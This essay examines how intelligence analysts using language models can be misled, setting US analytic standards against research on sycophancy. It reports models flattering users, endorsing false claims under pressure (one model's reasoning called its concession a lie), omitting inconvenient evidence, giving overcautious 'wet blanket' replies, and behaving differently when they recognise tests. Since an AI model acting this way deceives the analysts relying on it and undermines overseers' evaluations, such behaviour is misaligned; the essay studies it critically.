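# External verification standards for intelligence analysts who use language models

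## What are analytic standards, and why do they matter when analysts use language models?

Analytic standards are written rules for how intelligence analysts reason and report. The main US standards require analysts to describe their sources, say how uncertain they are, distinguish evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations. US intelligence leaders issued the first version in 2007, after agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and designed it to address human error. Analysts now do a growing share of this work with language models, which tend to agree with their users. Agencies are using the models even though it is still unclear whether rules made for people can keep judgments based on evidence when a model helps form them.

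Intelligence analysts work for people such as policymakers and military planners, who must make decisions about things they cannot see for themselves, like another government's deliberations or an enemy's missiles. *AI and Expertise*, written under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe the world for them and interpret what it observes. Other officers recruit the sources and take the satellite photographs, and analysts work out what the information means.

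An analytic product is a written or visual assessment that an intelligence organisation sends to the people who will use it. It may be a short item in the US president's daily briefing or a long study of another country's army. A typical product supports a central argument with a few strong pieces of evidence, according to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a study that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US technology-policy group, ran with an Australian institute. The reader never sees the reports that the analyst read and left out. Most readers can't redo the work, so they have to trust how the analyst did it, and standards exist to give them some reason for that trust.

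A language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of words in a very large body of text. When a user types a question or supplies a document, the program uses those patterns to write a reply, such as a summary, a translation or an argument.

### The Iraq estimate and the rules that followed

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They used it to tell policymakers that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004). The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a 511-page report on the intelligence failures. *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (PBS NewsHour, 2004)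 quotes the report as finding the failures particularly in "analytical trade craft". Tradecraft is the profession's word for its working methods.

The committee concluded, in findings reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that most of the key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. It found that the agencies had not properly explained their uncertainty, and that a collective "group think" had led analysts, collectors and managers to presume that Iraq had active weapons programmes. In a few significant places it also found "layering", where analysts built a new assessment on an earlier judgment without carrying over its uncertainty.

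Layering uncertain judgments can make a conclusion seem more likely than it is. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that a factory makes a certain chemical, 80% likely that the army is the buyer if the factory does make it, and 80% likely that the army wants it for weapons if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, but an analyst who treats the first two judgments as facts will report 80%. Anyone who builds on a language model's summary of last year's assessment runs the same risk if the summary has lost a "probably".

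The WMD Commission (2005) told the president that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious errors in analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumption. It found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence. The analysts had reported what they believed, which means that a large group of trained people can be badly wrong together without anyone lying. The commission advised policymakers to question analysts sharply, sometimes "to the point of discomfort", about what they did not know and what else might be true. A language model that agrees with its user doesn't provide this questioning, so it can leave an analyst's honest mistakes unchallenged.

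Congress had already passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) in December 2004, with sections on alternative analysis, analytic integrity and objectivity. The integrity section, codified in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for the quality of finished products within 180 days. That person had to ensure that the products were timely, objective, free of political considerations and drawn from all available sources, and that they employed "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Congress left the agencies to define those standards.

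The job fell to Thomas Fingar, the first deputy director of national intelligence for analysis. In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024) recalls that the law set goals without clear guidance on how to reach them, and that the workforce resented it. Many analysts thought Congress was punishing everyone for the failings of a few, a complaint Fingar considers partly justified. He also says the case for reform relied on the convenient idea that bad intelligence had caused bad policy. The office was still established, led first by Nancy Bernkopf Tucker and then by Richard Immerman, both academics. It set up a joint training course for new analysts and evaluated work from every agency on selected topics. It sent Congress one combined report and showed each agency its own weaknesses privately.

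The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*. The first version came out on 21 June 2007, according to the current one. Marchio, a former colleague of Immerman's in the standards office, dates several other core directives to 2007 and 2008. ODNI revised ICD 203 in January 2015, and it now lists nine tradecraft standards.

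Fingar concedes that most of the required tradecraft was "essentially a repackaging of longstanding approaches and methods". If that is right, the analysts of 2002 already knew that they should separate evidence from assumption, and this knowledge did not prevent their mistakes. The reform mostly added external checks, in the form of a written list of standards and someone outside the analyst's own office who could check the product against it.

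### What the agencies use models for in late 2026

SCSP found that, as recently as 2024, managers at US and Australian intelligence agencies had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. They worried about technical flaws and unclear law, and some doubted that it could add much to an expert's work.

That caution has largely gone, at least in Washington. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, publicly described the agency's AI plans in unusual detail. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports him as saying that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency also plans to add AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, but the assistants would help to draft key judgments,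 edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. They would also sort incoming material and flag trends for a person to look at. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that all analytic platforms are due to have them within two years. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

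It is hard to establish how much of that first report a machine wrote. According to Semafor, no human was involved in writing it, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relying on Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". But *AI+Intelligence Summit*, published by SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls the same report "AI-assisted". Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), an enthusiastic account by an audience member, places the report in the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. If that is correct, the report may have passed on collected information without assessing it, and it would then tell us little about machine-written analysis.

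The plan for the coworkers is clearer and matters more. Key judgments are the main conclusions of a product, and in a long product they may be all a busy reader takes in. A tool that drafts them writes the first version of those conclusions, even if an analyst then does the thinking. Under the plan, the same kind of tool would also compare the draft with the standards.

More recently, on 30 June, the CIA's director also described the agency's "widespread adoption of AI". In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) promised "smart risks" and complained of a culture that had too often put process ahead of speed, but he also insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow". Amazon, which hosted the event and sells cloud computing to the agencies, reports that analysts already use language models to do repetitive tasks, find buried intelligence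 and complete translations that would once have taken hundreds of hours.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wants access to "all models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports that he said the aim is to help analysts, not replace them. Kosiba has also said that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce. According to the full remark, quoted by ExecutiveGov, the checking is meant to make sure that the agency complies with the law, but a lawful assessment can still be wrong. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September the NSA's cybersecurity chief looked forward to finishing tasks "much faster" than the days or weeks they now take.

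Military intelligence has its own tools, including ChatDIA. According to SCSP's account of the April summit, technical staff can set up ChatDIA for an operational command in as little as three months. Less is public about allied services. Semafor reports that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024, but doesn't say whether MI6 analysts draft with it.

### How a judgment can slip

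Suppose an analyst is using a language model to help judge whether troops gathering near a border are there for an exercise or an invasion. This could go wrong in some ways that predate language models and in others that are new.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model might rate the evidence as mixed, then rate the theory that the activity is an exercise as persuasive once the analyst remarks that it looks like one.

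Confirmation bias is the analyst's tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe. Here the analyst asks the model for every sign of an exercise but never for signs of an invasion.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it as one would check another source. For example, the analyst might copy the model's count of field hospitals into the draft without opening the imagery reports. SCSP reports that speakers at the April summit raised this worry and added that an adversary might have poisoned the model's confident answer.

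Any of these can contribute to judgment drift, a gradual change in an analyst's view or confidence that no new evidence justifies. For example, an analyst might think on Monday that an invasion is about as likely as not, and by Thursday, after a long series of exchanges with the model, think it very unlikely, even though no new reports have come in. An analyst should reconsider when a model points to a report they had missed, but this justified change of mind can feel much the same to them as drift.

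People within the profession have begun to describe something similar. Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error. Edmondson writes about digital systems in general, while Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, claims more bluntly that generative AI has quietly begun to rewrite how analysts think and decide. These are arguments from experienced people, not measurements. But if they are right that the change is slow and leaves no obvious mistake, an analyst cannot count on noticing it.

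### Four tests for a commitment

The natural remedy is to tie the judgment to an external commitment, which is a requirement set before the model answers that someone or something outside the exchange between analyst and model can check. For example, before opening the model, the border analyst could send a reviewer a written estimate that an invasion is 50% likely, and that the likelihood will fall to 20% if the field hospitals leave by Friday.

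Plenty of things look like commitments and would give way at the first push. Four tests help to tell whether one can resist drift:

1. Someone fixes it before the model answers.
2. An outsider can check it.
3. Whatever judges it is beyond the model's influence.
4. Breaking it costs something.

Timing matters because people are good at fitting a rule to an answer they have already read. If the analyst decides what the field hospitals mean only after the model has explained them away, that decision can't serve as a check on the model's answer.

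An outside reviewer must be able to check whether an analyst has met a standard. The reviewer can look up a dated probability, or open a cited report and see whether it contains the claim. A promise about a state of mind, such as a sincere resolution to stay sceptical, cannot serve as a standard because the reviewer has no way to check it.

The model's influence on the check is the least obvious of the four. What the model wrote on Thursday doesn't affect whether the troops cross the border. It can sway a human reviewer, though, especially one who reads only the model's summary and not the original reports. A second copy of the same model, used to check the first one's work, may share its errors.

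The consequences of breaking a standard determine whether analysts follow it when a deadline is an hour away and a manager already likes the draft. Those consequences may be a returned draft, a poor score or public embarrassment. The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products for failing to meet standards of tradecraft and political independence. That is a real consequence, but the review covered a decade of work, so it may have reached some analysts years after they made the judgments it penalized.

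## How does an agreeable model change an analyst's judgment?

Whether analysts need external commitments depends on how a model's agreement affects their judgment. Language models tend to agree with their users, largely because of how companies train them. The effect on people is less settled. In one experiment, an ordinary chatbot left people more confident but hardly ever right. In a much larger one, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot did better on questions with a correct answer than people who had no help.

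### Where the agreement comes from

Companies train language models partly on people's opinions of the models' replies. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which reply a rater would prefer. The company then adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its replies higher scores.

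Raters can easily tell which reply agrees with the user, but they often can't tell which is more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which found that replies matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that the reward model then learns to treat agreement as good in itself. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply 55 times out of 100 when two replies are equally accurate. The reward model will then score agreeing replies slightly higher, and training will push the language model towards agreement, including in some cases where a more accurate reply would otherwise have scored slightly higher.

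Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that most earlier evidence for this account was observational and did not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training procedure. They explain how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which then makes the model more agreeable. They also propose a correction that prevents any increase in agreement during this stage but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

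### Four kinds of agreement

Sycophancy covers several behaviours, some much easier for an analyst to notice than others. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by whether the model favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone.

The border analyst in the earlier example is judging whether troops are preparing for an exercise or an invasion. An agreeable model might endorse a false claim, such as that the troops have no live ammunition, when a report it was given shows that they do. It might praise a thin draft as rigorous. It might withhold criticism, such as that the main judgment rests on a single source. Or it might select evidence that fits the analyst's view, listing the announced end date and the soldiers' leave schedules but leaving out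 the blood supplies at the field hospitals.

An analyst who has the reports to hand can catch a false claim, and most people have some practice at discounting praise. Missing criticism or reports are harder to notice because nothing on the screen shows that they were left out. Researchers have mostly studied the errors that are easier to catch. Ye and colleagues count 44 papers on models that openly give in to users on checkable claims, but only 16 on slanted framing or selection in matters of opinion.

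They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of the researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar training on preferences is the main cause. The researchers agreed much less about which behaviours count. When a model favoured the user's position, they rated subtle forms such as selective evidence about as sycophantic as open agreement (1.20 against 1.13). When it favoured the user as a person, open flattery scored 1.15 on average and the subtle forms only 0.14. Many experts would therefore not call it sycophancy if a model softened its criticism to spare the user, but an analyst whose draft goes uncriticised still has a problem.

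Published tests of sycophancy measure different behaviors and can rank the same model differently. SycEval, which tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which tests whether models validate users and accept their framing when they ask for advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. An agency that chose a model on either score alone could easily buy the wrong one.

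### An experiment with three numbers

The clearest evidence on selected examples comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule they follow. Most people guess something like "numbers that go up by two" and test it with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. These sequences keep passing even when the real rule is much broader, so people grow confident in a rule that is too narrow.

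In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 online recruits play a version of the game with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The real rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, the player saw a sequence, stated a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the later sequences. Each player got one of five versions of the chatbot, assigned at random.

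| Version of the chatbot | How it chose sequences | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the player guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the player's guess but fit the real rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction on sequences, but told to praise the player's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the player's guess and the real rule | 8.4% |
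| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% |

Changes in confidence followed nearly the opposite order. Between the first and third rounds, players' confidence rose 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random sequences. Players who used the confirming chatbot and never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident.

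The gap in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could easily be chance, and the gap between the default and disconfirming ones is barely statistically significant. The gap between default and random is large and very unlikely to be chance, although more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating. The changes in confidence are also clear. The default result matters most for analysts, because that chatbot had not been told to agree and still did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm every guess.

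Random sequences also did better than sequences chosen to prove the player wrong. This is plausibly because a counterexample chosen to disprove one guess rules out only that guess. A player who gives up "goes up by two" after seeing 2-8-14 can move on to "goes up by equal steps", which is still wrong. Random sequences don't depend on the player's guess. If the same holds for intelligence work, asking a model to attack the analyst's favoured hypothesis may help less than showing the analyst evidence chosen by someone who didn't know which hypothesis the analyst favoured.

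### Why true examples can mislead a rational person

Every example the chatbot gave was a sequence that obeyed the game's real rule. The players went wrong because they misjudged how the chatbot had picked its examples.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how this works. A person's belief in a hypothesis after seeing an example should be proportional to their earlier belief multiplied by the probability of that example if the hypothesis is true:

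P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is the hypothesis and d is the example. The formula works as long as the person is right about where the examples come from. An honest source draws examples from the world, whatever the person believes, and with enough of them the person will come to favour the true hypothesis. A sycophantic chatbot draws them from the person's own guess. If someone guesses "goes up by two", it shows them 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. Random even numbers would rarely go up by two each time, so each sequence seems to favour the guess over the broader rule, "any even numbers". But the chatbot would have shown the same sequences under either rule, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

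Batista and Griffiths work out what would happen to a population of people who were perfectly rational except for this one mistake, if they stated each guess with the probability they assigned to it. The population's average beliefs would be the same after the conversation as before, but each person would grow steadily more certain of whatever they had happened to guess. None of these people has confirmation bias, so training analysts to resist their own biases would not solve the problem.

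In intelligence work, the examples a model gives an analyst are reports. Suppose that of 40 reports on troops at a border, 25 suggest an exercise and 15 suggest an invasion, and the model gives the analyst only eight of those that suggest an exercise. All eight are real, so a reviewer who opened them would find nothing wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to yes-or-no answers. Suppose the analyst is initially 50% confident that the troops are there for an exercise, and believes the model answers "yes" 80% of the time if this is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each "yes" is then four times as likely if the troops are on an exercise, so it multiplies the odds by four. Three "yes" answers raise the odds from even to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 64 to 1, which are probabilities of 80%, 94% and 98.5%.

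Now suppose that the analyst's wording reveals the answer they hope for, and that the model says "yes" 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. The correct probability is still 50% after three "yes" answers, or thirty. The analyst who reached 98.5% calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the model would say "yes" less often if the claim were false.

Real models probably fall in between. If the model says "yes" 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 60% of the time when it is false, three "yes" answers justify about 70% confidence. A "no" from this model is stronger evidence than a "yes", because it halves the odds while a "yes" raises them by only a third. One "no" therefore outweighs two "yeses". These calculations also treat each answer as independent evidence. Answers to three rewordings of one question about the same reports provide closer to one answer's worth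 of evidence than three, so even an analyst who was right about the 80% and 20% shouldn't go far above 80% confidence.

Analysts rarely know how often the model they use sides with the user, but published tests give some idea. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on two-option questions about philosophy, politics and language research, after a user had stated a view. With no special instructions, the model's answer matched the user's view between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, depending on the question set. A model that ignored the user would match about 50% of the time. The paper also tested the model on 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from either side, and in 24.6% of them the model told both parties they were not in the wrong. An analyst can run the same kind of check by asking the question again in a new conversation, as though they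 held the opposite view.

### What happens when the user keeps pushing

Many tests of sycophancy last only a few turns, while an analyst may spend a whole afternoon with a model. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in conversations of up to 25 turns. A language model played a mistaken user who never concedes and answers each reply with a new argument. The test used 100 questions that assume something false and 100 that assume a stereotype. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the user's mistaken belief as true in general, without conditions.

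| Model | False assumptions: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions where the model failed to correct the mistake in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own score. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models held out better on stereotypes because companies specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes but don't train them in the same way to defend facts.

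Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. When these models gave in to the user and the researchers could examine the reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one case, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and DeepSeek's model gave in on the twelfth turn even though its reasoning described agreeing as a lie.

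The kind of pressure mattered too. The models' positions weakened on 44.3% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, compared with 20.0% of those that used a fallacious logical argument. An analyst might make an emotional appeal with a fairly ordinary remark, such as "my branch chief will kill me if this changes again."

Few people argue with a model about traffic lights for 25 turns, so these figures are closer to a stress test than to a forecast of daily use. Models also change position in shorter conversations. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked ten models' positions through 289 conversations of five turns each. The model's position stayed the same in only 31.5% of them, and in 26.6% the model began neutral, or refused to take a side, and ended up agreeing with the claim. In real use, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations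 in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. Ye and colleagues report that the rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back.

In most of these cases the user applies the pressure. For example, an analyst thinks the troops are on an exercise, the model disagrees, and the analyst keeps objecting until it concedes. If the analyst then counts the concession as support, judgment drift has begun, because the only new thing in the conversation is the analyst's persistence. Tools that remember past conversations could carry the effect from one day to the next. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that every component that lets an AI agent adapt to its user, such as memory or a feedback loop, also lets agreement build up. The AI "coworkers" that the CIA is planning could have this problem if they record each analyst's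 earlier views.

### Do people's judgments get worse?

Some experiments suggest that a model's agreement influences people's judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 804 people accounts of personal disputes in which most human readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the narrator and read an AI reply. On a seven-point scale of how right they were, those whose reply took the narrator's side rated themselves about two points higher than those whose reply agreed with the human consensus. In another study, where participants talked with the model themselves, the difference was about one point.

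These studies compare an agreeable AI with a critical one, so they don't show whether people would have been better off with no AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested that with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including stock-market forecasts, sharing money and updating beliefs on evidence. Participants said which way they were leaning, some of them talked with a chatbot, and then all of them made a final choice.

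The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings on average. The gap between participants who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy on questions with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be even more agreeable, most of the benefit from hearing the other side seems to have disappeared, but people were still no more polarised than those who had no chatbot.

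Conlon and Schwardmann's result is the best evidence against the claim that flattery makes everyone more extreme, and it covers a much wider range of questions than the number game. Both results can be right. Conlon and Schwardmann explain theirs by saying that the chatbot's advice was informative enough to outweigh its slant. For example, someone who is weak on probability can learn from a reply that explains the calculation, even in a flattering tone. In the number game, the chatbot's choice of sequences was the only new evidence that players got. An analyst who asks how armies usually supply a large exercise is much like the person learning about probability, while one who asks the model to pick the relevant reports from a folder is closer to the players in the number game.

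Neither experiment suggests that analysts can tell from their own confidence whether a model has improved their judgment. Confidence rose along with accuracy in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, but it also rose with the default chatbot in the number game, where only 5.9% of players found the rule.

Other studies found smaller effects on opinion. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between the versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version, but the average change in confidence did not clearly differ. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, likewise reports that sycophancy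 affected how people experienced the conversation but not whether they changed their opinions.

One reason for the mixed results may be that warmth and one-sidedness have different effects. Rathje and colleagues tested them separately in a 2025 experiment, which Ye and colleagues summarise. Validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. If the same holds for analysts, removing a model's compliments would do less to protect their judgment than correcting its one-sided selection of facts.

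### What training has improved

Companies have been working on the problem at least since April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the fault is in asking people which reply they prefer. Even if that is right, other kinds of training can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic roughly halved it in conversations about relationships by training Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on synthetic data, and Ye and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other subjects.

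Anthropic also describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though with slightly more "wet blanket" replies, its term for excessively discouraging or moralising ones. Sonnet 5 still gave way on 74% of the false assumptions that users kept pressing in Tang and colleagues' long conversations.

Another weakness of company tests is that models increasingly recognise them as tests. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped what it did. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that scores well in company tests may therefore behave differently when an analyst uses it.

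Agencies can already make a model less agreeable with plain instructions, without waiting for better training. Naveed and Fain's version of GPT-5.4-mini that was instructed to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time after a user had repeatedly challenged it, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for one instructed to agree. All three did about equally well on general-knowledge questions without pressure, so the instructions affected how readily the model changed its answers under pressure rather than its initial accuracy.

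But people liked the accurate version less. They rated it 3.73 out of 5 for trust, against 4.26 for the ordinary version, and lower for respect and satisfaction. Its instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so a more tactful version might do better. Still, an agency that chose its tools by what analysts liked would be relying on much the same signal that made the models agreeable.

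### Would trained analysts do better?

None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts. Players in the number game were ordinary people who earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and had no stake in the answer. Analysts know their subject and write for reviewers who may challenge them. Experience with AI might help too, since people in Conlon and Schwardmann's study who used it at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than the others.

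Other differences make the analyst's position worse. The number game had a definite answer, but an analyst may wait months to learn what the troops were doing, or never find out. Analysts also have deadlines, and their conversations can run well past three rounds.

Expertise probably protects an analyst best against false claims and bad arguments, which an expert can recognise on sight. It protects less well against a model's selection of what to show. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, even a person who reasons perfectly goes wrong, because they don't know how the model chose what to show them. If the model leaves out the 15 reports that suggest an invasion, an analyst who has read all 40 will notice, but one who asked the model to do the reading can't, even after years of studying that army.

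## What does the US directive on analytic standards require, and can outsiders check it?

ICD 203 requires analysts to say how likely their judgments are, label their assumptions, consider other explanations and explain why a judgment has changed. A reviewer can check some of this by reading the finished product, but needs the underlying reports to check other parts, and can judge accuracy only after events have played out. Individual graders often disagree when they score products against the standards, though the average of three graders' scores is much more reliable than a single score.

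### Five standards, then nine more

Under ODNI's directive, every analytic product must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine more specific tradecraft standards:

1. **Sources:** describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods.
2. **Uncertainty:** say how likely the main judgments are, how confident the analyst is in their basis, and why.
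3. **Evidence and assumptions:** distinguish the underlying information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments.
4. **Alternatives:** assess other plausible explanations or outcomes.
5. **Relevance:** address what matters to the reader, and what follows from it.
6. **Argument:** open with a clear main message and support it with evidence and reasoning.
7. **Change:** explain how the judgments compare with those in earlier products.
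8. **Accuracy:** make the most accurate judgments that the information allows.
9. **Visuals:** use maps, charts and images where they help.

The ninth standard dates from about 2014, when President Obama began receiving his intelligence briefings on an iPad, according to CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), the report of a conference that ODNI sponsored. Neil Wiley, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, said there that ICD 203 describes the characteristics analysis should have rather than how to do it. An analyst can therefore comply with or without a model's help, and the directive doesn't mention AI.

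The objectivity standard comes closest to a rule about method. It requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias" and to watch for the influence of existing judgments. Analysts need to do both when they use a language model that tends to agree with them, but nobody can tell from a finished product how carefully they did so.

Nearly all of the directive's nine standards describe what products "should" do, and agencies may adapt them to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. The standards use "must" only for how analysts express probability and confidence.

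### How likely, and how sure

Analysts who state a probability in words must take the words from one of two sets:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 01–05% | almost no chance | remote |
| 05–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
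| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A product that mixes the two sets must include a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale has no term for certainty that something will or won't happen, and it leaves out phrases such as "some risk", which could mean almost any probability.

ODNI fixed these meanings long before analysts drafted with language models, so they make a good external commitment. But the ranges are wide. If an analyst's estimate of an invasion falls from 44% to 21%, the analyst can keep writing "unlikely" throughout, and the text may not show that the odds have fallen by a factor of about three. To justify that change, the analyst would need new evidence that is about three times as probable if no invasion is coming as it is if one is coming.

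Wide ranges also lose information that forecasters have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well supported that judgment is, given factors such as the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with one untested source might think an attack is 90% likely but have little confidence in that figure.

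ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader may take "We have high confidence that an invasion is unlikely" to mean that an invasion almost certainly won't happen, when "unlikely" allows a chance of up to 45%. Using two sentences avoids the confusion and leaves room for a reason: "An invasion is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because two independent sources have seen the army's orders." An analyst whose confidence comes from three model outputs that agree will struggle to give such a reason.

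### Assumptions, alternatives and changes of mind

The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong.

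ICD 203 refers to "analysts' assumptions", but a model's draft can contain assumptions that no analyst made. If the model writes that armies routinely take field hospitals on exercises, the analyst has to find out whether a report supports this. If none does, they can cut the sentence or adopt it as their own assumption. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, examined whether AI can meet the standards on assumptions and alternatives, and called for an update to the directive to make clear who owns the analysis.

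The directive calls for "systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses", particularly where uncertainty is high or an improbable event, such as a surprise invasion, would have serious consequences. Products should also name indicators, which are developments that would make an alternative hypothesis more or less likely if detected.

The standard on change addresses drift most directly. Analysts should state, without boilerplate, whether a product's main judgments match earlier ones, depart from them or cover a new topic, and should make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led to them. An analyst who has moved from "roughly even chance" to "unlikely" should therefore explain why.

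The comparison is with published analysis, so if an analyst's view drifts over a few days of talking to a model, there may be no earlier product to compare with the new draft. It is also easy to cite "different reasoning" to explain a change, because a model can produce as much reasoning as anyone wants.

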